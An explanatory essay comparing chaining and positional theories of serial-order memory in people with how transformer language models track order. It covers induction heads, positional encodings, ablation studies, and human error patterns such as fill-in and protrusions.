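# How transformers represent the order of a sequence, by chaining or by position, and why it matters for oversight

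## The two accounts of serial order, and what a transformer has to work with

Serial order is the problem of how a memory that holds several items keeps track of their sequence. A telephone number, for example, is useless if its digits are out of order. Psychologists have argued for well over a century about how memory stores this order. One answer is chaining, in which each item is linked to the next, so recalling one brings up the one after it. Another is a positional code, in which each item is linked to its place in the list, and the place is used to recall the item. *Implicit learning of what comes when and where within a sequence* describes the contrast as one between B coming after A and B being second. The same question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, nearly all of which share a design called the transformer. They repeat lists, quote documents and write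 out arguments step by step, so they must have some internal record of order.

People who supervise such a model mostly read its output in the order it was written. This is safest if the model works like a chain and finds each step from the last. A model that also tracks positions might settle on a later word first and then fill in the words that lead up to it, which would make the order of the text a poor guide to the order of the computation. More generally, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that makers and users of large models keep discovering behaviours, some of them harmful, years after training. They argue that working out the computation inside a model could explain such problems and perhaps catch some in advance. Memory for order is a small, well-defined piece of that computation,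 and psychologists have already worked out what the rival accounts of it predict.

### Links and places

Chaining is the idea that comes to mind first, as Guida and Lavielle-Guida (2014), in *2011 space odyssey*, remark, and it goes back at least to Hermann Ebbinghaus's studies of memorised lists in 1885. As a formula:

$x_{n+1} = L\,x_n$

Here $x_n$ is the nth item and $L$ holds all the links. Cueing the memory with the current item retrieves the next one. Hurlstone notes in *Serial Recall*, a review of the human research, that a chain also needs a start marker because the first item has no predecessor.

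The positional account replaces the cue:

$x_n = M\,p_n$

Now $p_n$ is a vector that stands for place n, and $M$ stores the associations between places and items. Researchers disagree about what supplies the place vectors. In one model that Hurlstone describes, a window of active nodes slides along by one node per item. Another has a start marker that fades over the list and an end marker that grows, so the mixture of the two indicates roughly how far along an item is. In all these versions, neighbouring places have similar vectors, which matters for errors.

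Each account has a relative. In compound chaining, several earlier items together form the cue for the next one. (Psychologists also use the name for chains with extra links between items that are not adjacent, which is a separate idea, since such a chain can still take its cue from the last item alone.) Logan and Cox (2023), in *Serial Order Depends on Item-Dependent and Item-Independent Contexts*, give a formula for a cue of this sort:

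$c_{N+1} = \beta\,r_N + \gamma\,c_N$

The new cue $c_{N+1}$ is a blend of the item just presented, $r_N$, and the old cue, $c_N$, with $\gamma$ chosen to keep the cue's length constant. Earlier items fade but stay in the mixture. At $\beta = 1$ only the last item remains, and the formula reduces to simple chaining. Logan and Cox object to the word "chain" for the model as a whole, because it compares the entire cue with stored cues by similarity and follows no links between items. The important point here is that the cue is built from the items.

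Ordinal accounts represent order only by differences in the items' strength, without links or positions. In the primacy model, which *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* uses for its simulations, the first item starts with a given activation and each later item has one unit less than the one before. To recall the list, the model adds random noise to the activations and picks the item with the largest. It then suppresses that item so that the next strongest can be recalled. *The Working Memory Model and the relationship between immediate serial recall* lists the ordinal, positional and chaining families and notes that many theories mix them.

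### K R B R T

Suppose a person or program has to repeat the list K R B R T. Each letter is represented by a vector of length one, at right angles to the vectors for the other letters.

For the list K R B R T, a simple chain stores four links: K to R, R to B, B to R, and R to T. Cueing it with K correctly produces R, but cueing it with R produces B and T in equal parts, with no way to tell from the cue which should come next. A memory that breaks the tie at random has a one in four chance of recalling the whole list correctly. Half the time it produces K R T and stops, because no link leads on from T. In the remaining quarter of cases, it repeats the R B loop at least once more than it should.

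Language models have a similar problem. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models copy random text almost perfectly but sometimes copy too much or stop early on long stretches of repeated characters. The paper attributes this to the model no longer being able to tell where to continue by matching what it has already copied against the original.

A compound cue resolves the difficulty, but by a smaller margin than one might expect. With $\beta = 0.6$ in the formula above, a value Logan and Cox use in their illustration, the current cue after the second R contains a good deal of R and some B. It matches the cue stored with T perfectly, at 1.00, and the cue stored with B at 0.81. T is the better match, but a little noise could reverse the result.

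For the positional account, Logan, Cox and colleagues, in *No Position-Specific Interference from Prior Lists in Cued Recognition*, write down what they take to be the common core of such theories. When the memory activates place j, the item at place i receives the activation

$a(i\,|\,j) = s\,\rho^{|i-j|}$

where s is the strength of the tie (1 for the current list) and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the activation spreads. With $\rho = 0.3$, the cue for place three gives B an activation of 1, each R 0.3, and K and T 0.09. The repeated letter causes no confusion about what follows it, since R is not the cue for anything.

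The weakness lies elsewhere. Add noise, and now and then the second R beats B to place three. The memory suppresses that R and moves on to place four, where B and T are now level at 0.3. Most positional theories also give earlier items a slight advantage, which tips the balance to B. The result is K R R B T, with two neighbours swapped. (If the memory keeps a single entry for the letter R, the two activations add up to 0.6 at place three, and any $\rho$ above 0.5 would make R the outright winner there.)

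This list is hardest for an ordinal memory, because R would have to be both second strongest and fourth strongest. *Recalling visual serial order for verbal sequences* gives an example with digits, in which strengths alone can hold 2, 6, 3, 9, 5 but not 2, 6, 3, 3, 5. The usual repair is to give each occurrence its own entry in memory, but those entries must then be tied to positions, which brings back the positional code.

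| | Simple chaining | Positional code |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | The items after the repeats compete (B and T after R) | Each occurrence has its own place, so the items after it do not compete |
| Errors between neighbours | No ready way for an earlier item to take a later one's place | Common, and rarer with distance |
| What follows an error | Recall continues from the wrong item, or stops if the cue is lost | The next place gives a fresh cue, and the skipped item tends to come next |
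| Access to the nth item | One link at a time from the start | Directly, from place n |
| Backward recall | Needs backward links, or a new run from the start for each item | The same places in reverse order |

The right-hand column depends partly on mechanisms other than the place cue. Suppression and the advantage for early items favour the skipped item over the one further on, which a place cue alone does not do. The left-hand column applies only to the simple chain. Logan and Cox describe a chaining model with backward links, each weaker than its forward counterpart by a constant factor. Such a model can recall backwards and can put an earlier item in a later place.

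The last two rows are weaker tests than they look. People take longer to retrieve items from later in a list. Abrahamse, van Dijck and colleagues (2014) count this as a success for chaining in *Finding the answer in space*, but they also show how a search that moves along a line of places from one end would produce the same delay. Hurlstone leaves backward recall out of the review's benchmarks because people can do it in so many ways that it is arguably the least diagnostic benchmark.

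### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. A layer's addition stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

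Information moves between tokens only through attention. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the residual stream at every token: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what the current token needs, the key what a token has to offer, and the value what it will hand over. The head compares the query at token i with the key at token j and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

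$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)$

The head then sums the values in those proportions, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and writes the result into the residual stream at token i. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separate from what it copies. This fits both accounts of order, because a query could contain an item ("whatever came after R") or a position ("whatever is third").

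In the usual kind of language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the sequence K R B R T, the first R therefore cannot draw on the B that follows it, so a chaining link from R to B has to be stored at the B, as a record that R came before it. A later R can then attend to the token with that record, which is roughly what an induction head does. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) finds matching behaviour in models, which, after a repeated token, favour the token that followed it the first time, at a lag of +1.

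Links can also come from training. "Barack" raises the probability of "Obama" even with no other context, because training has stored the connection in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that define the network. Elhage and colleagues trace the simplest connections of this sort to a direct path from the input token to the output, with no attention involved. The weights contain nothing about a random list in the prompt, so the model must build whatever record it needs as it processes the list. A model could easily represent the alphabet, which it learned in training, differently from K R B R T, which appears only in the context.

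Attention compares contents, and contents carry no order. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) makes the point formally: without further structure, shuffling the input makes no difference to attention. Designers therefore supply a positional encoding. The original transformer adds to each token's vector a set of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, which *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives as

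$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\left(pos / 10000^{2i/d}\right)$

for the even dimensions, with d the length of the vector and cosines for the odd ones. Moving along the text by a fixed number of tokens then amounts to a fixed rotation of these waves, so a head can learn to look, say, one token back from wherever it is. RoPE, the common method now, rotates the queries and keys themselves, and the angle between them reflects the distance between their tokens. ALiBi, a simpler scheme, lowers the attention score as the distance grows.

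*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) tested how much of a transformer's sensitivity to order comes from its positional encoding. It trained small transformers on random binary sequences, with four kinds of encoding and with none, and measured how much their predictions varied when the input was reordered. The variance was about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ without an encoding, which is zero within the computer's rounding error, and between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ with any of the four. The paper concludes that order sensitivity comes from the encoding, not the architecture. That seems too strong for ordinary language models. The experiment used an output stage that pools over the whole sequence and is blind to order by design. In a model that hides later tokens, the first token can read only itself while the fifth can read five tokens, and this difference gives a faint clue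 to position even without an encoding.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have three main ways of intervening in such a network. One is ablation, in which they remove a part, for instance by setting one head's output to zero, and see which behaviour suffers. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) ablated induction heads to find out how they shape the pattern of lags in a model's output. If a behaviour clearly gets worse, it depends on the part removed, but a lack of change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another head can do the same job.

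Patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model is repeating K R B R T and is about to write the third item. A researcher copies the activation that seems to serve as the cue into a second run, where the model is repeating G F D H S and is about to write F. If the activation encodes a position, the model should skip F and write D, the third item in the second list. If it encodes the letter just written, R, the patch should not favor D, because the second list contains no R. The method depends on correctly guessing where the cue is, and copying too much will transfer the item and its position together.

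Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the residual stream, $x \to x + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $d$ represents "later in the list", adding it should make the model retrieve later items. A large $\alpha$ can also push the network into states that no text would produce, so a dramatic effect may not reflect how the model normally represents order.

### Three things called position

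"Position" has three meanings in this field, and finding one of them in an experiment does not establish the others. For example, a prompt might have forty tokens of instructions followed by K R B R T, with one token per letter.

The token index of B is 43. The architecture works with this number, which changes if someone adds a sentence to the instructions. B is also third in the list, but no positional encoding supplies this ordinal position. The model has to learn where lists begin and what counts as one item, which gets harder when items are several tokens long. B also has an offset from every other token. It is two tokens after K, two before T, and one after the nearest R.

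Offsets can support either account. A head that always reads one token back uses position, but it supplies the previous token, which is what a chain needs. An offset from a fixed landmark instead gives a token's position relative to that landmark. Guo and colleagues built a transformer that measures each token's distance from a marker at the start of the text. Ordinary RoPE and ALiBi would not work for this because they change only the attention weights, and in a run of identical letters every value is the same, whatever its weight. Guo and colleagues therefore rotated the values. Each head records the distance modulo a small prime, and the remainders together identify any distance below the product of the primes.

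The models trained on this plan copied almost perfectly up to a length of about 5005, which is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13. Just beyond that length, accuracy fell sharply on random and moderately repetitive text, which is good evidence that the models were using the offsets. When every item is one token long, an offset from the start of the list identifies an item's position as well as an ordinal number does.

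### Why the output looks like a chain

A language model writes one token, adds it to the context, and computes the next token from everything so far. The output therefore has the form of a chain, whatever mechanism the model uses internally. After K R B, a model might write R by looking up what followed B, which is chaining, or by counting three items written and retrieving the fourth, which is positional.

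Mistakes should be more revealing, and psychologists have relied on them heavily. *Unchained memory* (Henson, Norris and colleagues, 1996) used people's errors to argue against chaining. But richer theories make the two accounts hard to tell apart again. *Serial memory* (2021) analyses a model whose cues are fading traces of earlier items. Some settings turn it into a classic chain. Under most others, position codes mathematically equivalent to those of the positional theories can be recovered from its cues, and with those codes the model can reproduce the positional theories' predictions exactly. *The nature of serial order coding in verbal working memory* (Xiao, 2025) concludes that there is still no direct proof of how people code order.

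With a model, an experimenter can also alter the output, for example by writing K R T into it and letting the model continue. A simple chain has no item linked to T that could come next, while a positional code continues with the fourth item, R. If the model writes R, that is evidence against simple chaining but not against compound chaining, because K and R are still part of the compound cue and may be enough to retrieve the next item. To distinguish compound chaining from a positional code, the experimenter has to change the cue inside the network and leave the written text as it is.

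## People recalling lists of letters

George Ladd and Robert Woodworth proposed the positional account in 1911, a generation after Ebbinghaus's work on chaining. For decades no experiment decided between the two accounts, according to Osth and Hurlstone's *Do item-dependent context representations underlie serial order in cognition?*, a critique of a recent item-based theory.

In 1951 the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley used skilled action to argue against chaining. A pianist's fingers move too fast, he argued, for the sensation of one stroke to trigger the next. People also put the same few movements or words into many different orders, so a fixed link from each to its successor could not determine what comes next. Lashley concluded that a higher-level plan must set the order of the individual elements. His argument is strong against a chain of movements and sensations, but weaker against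 a chain in memory, where one stored item can retrieve another without any movement and a person can form new links for every list. Psychologists were still building chaining models of list memory in 1989.

### Letters that sound alike

The experiments that turned most of the field against chaining used letters whose names rhyme. People often mix up the order of such letters, for example P, D and T, and do better with letters that don't rhyme, such as K, X and L. Henson and colleagues alternated the two kinds, as in P K D X T L.

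A simple chain predicts that a confusable letter in this list will harm recall of the distinct letter after it. Suppose the vectors for P, D and T have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, while those for K, X and L are distinct from every other letter's. The chain has stored the links P to K, D to X and T to L. Cueing it with D produces X at a strength of 1, but also K and L at 0.5 each, so people should recall X less accurately even when they have recalled D correctly. Recall of X should be worse still when they have written T in D's place, because T is the cue for L.

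In all three of Henson and colleagues' experiments, young adults saw six or seven consonants one at a time and tried to recall them in order as soon as the last had disappeared. They read the letters silently and wrote their answers in the first two experiments, and read the letters aloud and spoke their answers in the third.

People made more errors on the confusable letters than on the distinct ones between them, so accuracy plotted against position zigzags. A chaining model could also produce a zigzag. The evidence against chaining comes from comparing recall of distinct letters, such as K, X and L, in alternating lists and in lists with no confusable letters. Confusable neighbours often made no difference to how well people recalled the distinct letters, and they didn't change the type of error that followed them. Alan Baddeley, who co-wrote the study, had found much the same in 1968,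 and some later experiments even found that people recalled distinct letters better in alternating lists than in lists of only distinct letters.

The paper's title says that these error patterns "rule out" chaining, which goes too far. The prediction assumes that the letter a person writes becomes the next cue. But a person might correctly retrieve D from memory and write T by mistake because the two sound alike. If D remains the cue, X still comes next, as it should. Osth and Hurlstone tested this in Gordon Logan's model, which uses the blended cue described above. The model produced the sawtooth at nearly all of the sixteen settings they tried, four of which made it a simple chain.

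With this repair, almost 40% of the model's responses at the worst settings were letters from outside the list, an error that people rarely make. Osth and Hurlstone then required each response to fit the memory cue as well as the sound, which removed nearly all of these intrusions. With β, the weight on the latest item, at 0.45, the curves now looked reasonably like people's, but the model repeated letters in 11 to 22% of its responses, which people seldom do. The simple chain, at β = 1, made hardly any errors under the stricter rule, so it could not show the effect. When Osth and Hurlstone put the similarity into the item vectors, as in the calculation above, the errors fell on the distinct letters, the reverse of what people do.

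The sawtooth rules out chains in which the written letter, or a code based on its sound, serves as the next cue. It is not direct evidence for positions, because the primacy model, which has only a gradient of strengths, reproduces it with the same kind of output stage. Most positional theories rely on such a stage too, so if the repair is ad hoc in a chaining model, it is also ad hoc in the rival models.

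### Where the wrong letters go

In the same experiments, most transpositions covered short distances. A simple chain has no obvious way to explain this, but a chain with remote links can if the links weaken with distance. K then retrieves D most strongly, X less strongly and T less strongly still. Backward links can explain letters recalled too late in the same way. Transpositions are therefore evidence against the simplest chain, but little evidence against more elaborate ones.

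People's responses after a mistake are more informative. Suppose someone recalling P K D X T L writes P and then D. They might go back to the skipped K, which psychologists call fill-in, or continue from D to X, which they call infill. In short lists, fill-in is usually about twice as common. A chain with stronger forward links than backward links should produce more infill, because D is the cue for X.

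That evidence came into question in 2012, when Solway and colleagues found mostly infill in several data sets with longer lists than usual and fitted them with a chaining model. Osth and Hurlstone report that Farrell, Hurlstone and Lewandowsky replied in 2013 by analysing 21 data sets from shorter lists, and that most of those sets showed fill-in. The 2013 paper also examined an experiment with lists of different lengths, where infill dominated in the longer ones.

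Part of the disagreement may come from forgotten items. A person who has forgotten K and has no way to leave a blank will write P D X. A scorer then counts X as continuing from an error, though the person may know that D was third. Osth and Dennis tested this in 2015 with six-item lists. Fill-in was more common than infill when people only had to put the items back in order, or when the same small set of items came up on every trial. When every list used new words, neither was more common if people could not mark a gap, but fill-in was more common if they could. Infill in long lists may still reflect chaining, but a good deal of it could result from people having no way to mark gaps.

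The best evidence for positional theories comes from errors called protrusions. When a person trying to recall the third item of a list produces an item from the previous list instead, it is most often that list's third item. A shared cue for third place explains this directly, but links between items within each list do not. One objection was that experimenters tend to reuse a small set of letters, and that people rely on positions only to cope with the resulting confusion. Osth and Dennis found protrusions even with words that never appeared twice, so reuse cannot be the whole explanation.

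A similar error occurs within a single list. When people recall nine items presented in groups of three, and put an item in the wrong group, they tend to keep its position within the group, so they recall the second item of one group as the second item of another.

Chaining could produce protrusions if recall switched to the previous list at the start and followed it along. Protrusions should then come in runs, but they rarely do. Only about 6 or 7% of intrusions from the middle and earlier parts of the previous list were immediately followed by another from the same list.

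### Context made of items

Logan's model revived chaining. In two experiments with 24 people each, participants typed strings of letters they could see, recalled strings shown for one second, and reported strings shown for a tenth of a second. The model fitted the individual responses in all three tasks without position codes, but it failed on fill-in, the tendency to go back for a skipped letter. People were about 3.8 times as likely to go back as to carry on, while the model's ratio was about 0.58.

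Lohnas (2024) explains why in *A Retrieved Context Model of Serial Recall and Free Recall*. Retrieving an item adds it to the cue, and only items that came later in the list have that item in their stored contexts. With β = 0.6 again, and ignoring how the letters sound, suppose the person recalls P and then D. The cue then matches the context stored with X at 0.87 and the one stored with K at 0.80, so the model tends to move on to X.

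Logan had suggested a remedy, which was to mix the cue from the start of the list, $c_1$, back into the current one:

$c_{cue} = \lambda\,c_1 + \lambda'\,c_N$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the start and $\lambda'$ keeps the length of the cue at one. Early items match the start best, so the mixture favours K. With $\lambda = 0.25$, K matches at 0.86 and X at 0.84. But in the original fits, the best value of $\lambda$ was practically zero, and Osth and Hurlstone saw this as strong evidence against the model.

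Logan and Cox then found mistakes in the original program. One was that it added the start cue at every response, when the idea was that people return to the start after noticing an error. They refitted the trials with skipped letters and got average weights between about 0.15 and 0.27, with only one person in one condition having a weight of zero. The corrected model produced more fill-in than infill, but still less fill-in than people did, and Logan and Cox present it as a proof of concept. It also depends on a substantial new assumption, that people detect their own error and respond by going back to the start, and the items in the cue still favor moving forward through the list.

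Protrusions, in which someone recalls an item from an earlier list at the position it held there, were harder for the model to reproduce. Osth and Hurlstone gave two successive lists similar start cues, so that the model could mistake one for the other. At some settings it did produce items from the earlier list in the right positions, but only because it switched to that list and continued through it, which people do not do. When the researchers made the items similar instead, the intruding items kept their positions only at the end of the list.

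In 2022, Caplan and colleagues published a chaining model that addresses this problem. As Logan and Cox describe it, every list begins from the same start signal, and earlier lists stay in memory with weaker links. Suppose the earlier list was G F H S and the current one is P K D X. The start signal brings up P together with a faint G. The person usually says P and occasionally G, but either way the next cue is the whole mixture of P and faint G, which brings up K and a faint F. If the person says F, it comes second, as it did in the earlier list. Saying F does not make H more likely to come next, because the cue for the third letter is still the mixture of K and faint F, rather than F alone.

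The two chains run in parallel from a common start, so the number of steps taken serves as the position, and no part of this memory represents second place. Caplan and colleagues fitted the model to several sets of data, and it accounted for protrusions well. This considerably weakens the best argument for position codes, because a protrusion shows that two lists share some cue at that point, and a chain can supply one.

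The same method worked less well in Logan's model. Runs of protrusions became rarer, but the model made many errors within the list and tended to jump to the end. Logan and Cox got better behaviour from a version that relies on the retrieved item when it fits the current cue and more on the mixture when it does not. They say this needs much more work.

They tried changing the item-based model to fit grouped lists, and conceded that no reasonable change would make a letter keep its position within the group when it moved to the wrong group. They argue that people use position codes on some trials and item-based cues on others, or use both at once. In their simulations of nine-item lists, using positions on 20% of trials was enough to produce the characteristic errors. A rare error can therefore show that a person used positions on that trial, but it doesn't show which method the person used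 on other trials.

A weakness of this argument is that a mixture of two strategies can fit many different results. But it has independent support from errors that look like the product of links. Intrusions from the previous list tend to follow an item that appeared in both lists, as if the shared item had cued recall of its old neighbour. A purely positional memory doesn't explain this pattern. According to Lohnas, no model as of 2024 accounted for everything people do after an error.

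### What people learn from practice

If people use both kinds of cue, practice on lists that preserve only one of them should change the errors. *Item-dependent cues in serial order are tracked by the magnitude* (Lindsey and Harrison, 2025) analyses nine experiments based on this idea. Some of the six-letter lists rotated from one trial to the next, so that P K D X T L became L P K D X T. Each letter moved through every position but kept its neighbours, except where the rotation cut the list. Other lists were scrambled, so that letters kept neither their neighbours nor their positions. The newest experiment, with 223 people, also included lists that never changed.

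Lindsey and Harrison expected people to continue from the wrong letter in the rotated lists, where only the links between letters were useful to learn. Fill-in was more common than continuing in every case, but by different margins. The table gives the probability of each response after someone in the newest experiment recalled a letter too early.

| Practised list | Skipped letter next (fill-in) | Following letter next (infill) | Ratio |
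|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every time | 0.55 | 0.28 | 1.99 |
| Rotated | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.72 |
| Scrambled | 0.54 | 0.20 | 2.77 |

The eight earlier experiments showed the same pattern. In recall, the ratio was 1.81 for rotated lists and 2.64 for scrambled ones. In typing, where the letters stayed in view, the ratios were 1.38 and 2.23, respectively.

Two results suggest that the ratio fell because links had grown stronger, and not because people stopped relying on positions, which rotation makes useless. First, infill was more common in lists that never changed than in scrambled lists, even though positions in the unchanged lists were perfectly reliable. Second, when people jumped ahead to the last letter of a rotated list, they were more likely than with the other lists to write the first letter next, though they had usually written it already. In a rotated list, the first letter is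 the one that has followed the last on most earlier trials.

In the older debate, psychologists had treated the mere presence of fill-in as evidence against chaining. Here, fill-in appeared even when people were clearly using links, though its size varied between conditions. The finding is still evidence against a memory that has only links, because such a memory should not favour fill-in in any of these conditions.

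People learn both kinds of association even when they do not know there is a sequence. *Implicit learning of what comes when and where within a sequence* used a search task in which people looked for a tilted T among 31 rotated Ls and pressed a key to show which way it leaned. On most trials, the T's location followed one of two fixed four-step sequences. People responded to each sequence hundreds of times over three sessions. The analysis excluded the five people who could describe much of what they had learned.

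Test blocks then separated the two kinds of knowledge. In some, a familiar location kept its place in the sequence but followed a location that had never been used. In others, it followed its usual predecessor but at the wrong place in the sequence. The 21 remaining participants showed they had learned both, and neither alone could explain how much faster they became. Position mattered very early, and the links between locations gained influence later. This was one small experiment on reaction times, and the result may not carry over to lists that people are deliberately trying to remember.

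Brain recordings show that position can have a separate signal. In *Decoding hierarchical control of sequential behavior in oscillatory EEG activity*, Kikumoto and Mayr (2018) had people memorise sequences of up to nine line orientations, arranged in groups of three, and cycle through them while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. A classifier could identify from the rhythms of that activity which orientation was due and, separately, whether it was first, second or third in its group. In the last of the three experiments, every transition between orientations occurred equally often, so participants could not have relied on simple links from one orientation to the next.

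This is close to the plan Lashley had in mind. But Kikumoto and Mayr designed the task to make people rely on such a plan, and they note that decoding a signal does not show that it causes behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that people can represent position separately from content, but weaker evidence about how they usually remember a list.

### Recalling a list backwards

To reverse six letters, a person using a chain with only forward links has to run through six letters, then five, then four, and so on, which makes 21 retrievals, with the longest pause at the beginning. A positional memory, or a chain with backward links, needs only six. The pauses ought to differ between these cases, but they would reflect the person's method at least as much as the underlying memory, and a person can change method partway. Someone might give the last two letters while their sound is still fresh,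 then run silently through the list to find the rest. Someone else might picture the letters in a row and read them from right to left.

Forward recall also reveals little about backward links. Lohnas gives these links less weight when people must recall a list in order than when they may recall it in any order, because a backward link brings up the wrong item in ordered recall. A person could therefore have learned backward links but show little sign of them until asked to recall the list in reverse.

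Recall can also move backwards through a list without backward links. Logan and Cox simulated two kinds of retrieval using the contexts from Logan's model. The simulation never moved back in the list when the cue was only the last item, but it did when the cue was the whole context, because neighbouring contexts resemble each other equally in both directions.

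## Repeating a random list

Language models show chaining most clearly when they repeat a list of random words. The model can't use meaning to predict the next word in such a list, and researchers know which attention heads link each word to the next and can switch those heads off.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a model reads the list K R B T and then R again. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small transformers consisting only of two layers of attention heads continue the list. The circuit that does this needs one head from each layer.

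The first-layer head is a previous-token head. At every token, it reads the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream. The first R then carries a record of K, B a record of R, and T a record of B.

The head in the second layer is the induction head. At the second R, its query represents the current letter, R. Its keys come from the records, so the key at B represents R, the letter before B. The query matches only that key, so the head attends to B and copies it forward, which raises the probability that the model writes B. If the model writes B, that becomes the current letter, and the same steps raise the probability of T.

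Each letter cues the next, as in a simple chain. A single layer could not do this, because its keys would hold only the letters, and the query would find the first R instead of B. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random sequences repeated three times, where learned pairs such as "Barack Obama" are no help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens. According to a later correction to the paper, two of the induction heads also use a head that reads the last several tokens, so they may match on more than one earlier letter, which would be closer to compound chaining.

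To find such heads in larger models, researchers repeat a long random list and measure how much each head attends to the right token. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* used N = 1,000 common tokens. A head's induction score is its average attention to the right token, taken over all but the last token of the second copy:

$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$

Here $a_{N+k,\,k+1}$ is the attention weight from the kth token of the second copy to token k + 1 of the first. For K R B T K R B T, the score is the average of three weights: from the second K to the first R, from the second R to the first B, and from the second B to the first T. A head that puts all its attention on these targets scores 1.

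The score measures where a head attends but not how it finds the place. In the test sequence, the right token is always N − 1 tokens back, so a head that ignored the words and always attended 999 tokens back would also score 1. A model is unlikely to learn this, but it is more plausible over shorter distances.

### Five hundred words and one repeat

The same study tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. It used a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The prompt was a list of 500 common English words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle of the list. It contained no instruction to recall the list. The study recorded the probability of each list word coming next and averaged it over 5,000 random orders, so that natural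 pairs such as "blue" and "sky" would not distort the result.

Five of the eight models had a clear peak at lag +1, the word that had followed the repeated one. These were both versions of Qwen, both versions of Gemma and the instruction-tuned Mistral. Base Mistral peaked at lag 0, so it favoured writing the same word again. Both versions of Llama had a nearly flat curve with a slight rise at +1.

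Most of the peaks are low probabilities. A model that guessed evenly among the 500 words would give each one 0.2%. Base Gemma gave the successor 7.1%, but base Qwen gave it only 0.17%, because most of its probability went to words outside the list. The curves therefore show which list word is most probable relative to the others, though the model would usually be unlikely to write it.

The study then removed from 1 to 300 heads, in order of their induction scores. As a control, it removed equal numbers of random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability of the successor, in percent.

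| Model | 1 high-scoring head removed | 100 removed | 300 removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 6.76 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 4.30 | 1.42 | 1.49 | 6.87 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.44 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Removing high-scoring heads lowered the peak wherever one existed, and nearly all of the drop came from removing the first hundred. Removing them from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers lowered it less, so the heads involved are spread through the network.

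Removing random heads, as a control, unexpectedly raised the probability of the successor in every model except base Gemma. The study suggests that some of the other heads oppose or dilute copying in the intact model. This is consistent with the high-scoring heads being the source of the peak, but it also means that the size of the peak depends on much besides the strength of the link. In base Gemma, which had the largest peak, removing 100 random heads did nearly as much damage as removing 100 targeted ones. The heads' scores are also closer together than the term "high-scoring" suggests. In the instruction-tuned Llama, for example, they average 0.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

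### Fourteen letters

A second experiment tested recall directly. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 different letters. A copy followed each of the first nine, and the model had to copy the tenth. Mistral and Gemma did not reliably learn the task from these examples, so the results come from Llama and Qwen.

With no heads removed, the instruction-tuned Llama moved from one letter to the next one in the list with probability 0.98, and Qwen did so with probability 0.97. Llama can therefore follow a list, despite its flat curve in the first experiment, but a single repeated word is apparently not enough to make it start copying. Removing 50 high-scoring heads lowered Llama's probability to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Qwen's probability fell to zero without the high-scoring heads and was 1.00 without the random ones.

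These effects are much larger than those in the 500-word test, though again there are exceptions. In base Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more harm than removing 25 high-scoring ones (0.46 against 0.54). Removing 100 random heads also ruined recall in most models, so the comparison is informative only when fewer heads are removed.

A model could also solve this task by position. Every copy comes right after its list, so the next letter to write is always the same number of tokens back, and nine examples might be enough for the model to learn that distance. The 500-word prompt gives no such examples, so although its peak is weaker, it is better evidence that the repeated word itself is the cue.

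### The human curve

Psychologists usually measure lags in free recall, in which people may report a list in any order. After recalling a word, people most often recall the one that followed it. The probability falls with distance in both directions, but is higher for later words than for earlier ones at the same distance. In the language models, almost all of the preference is for the next word in the list, at lag +1.

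The comparison is loose, because the models weren't told to recall anything and people could recall the list in any order. People who have to recall a list in order also mostly move forward one item at a time. Still, the models' curve lacks the human preference for near neighbours on both sides.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) had argued for a closer resemblance. The paper compared induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), a leading account of free recall. CMR uses a blended context much like Logan and Cox's cue. A recalled word brings back the context in which the person studied it, and that context is the cue for the next word. The model can recall the list as a strict chain when β, the weight on the latest word, is 1, and it produces a curve like the human one when β is 0.7.

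To connect CMR with transformers, Ji-An and colleagues used a second version of the induction circuit. In K R B T R, a first head at the second R finds the earlier R and retrieves its position. A later head then finds the token at the next position, which is B. The letter R is still the cue, but the circuit uses the position of the earlier R to get to B. In CMR, the stored context plays the role that position plays here.

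Ji-An and colleagues gave twelve models repeated lists of 100 common words. They measured how strongly each head attended to the words from five places before to five places after the matching word, then fitted CMR to each head's curve. For the 20 heads with the highest induction scores, the average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those for people. Removing the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best made most of the models worse at using earlier text to predict later text. The researchers add that this doesn't show that the heads matter because their curves have a human-like shape.

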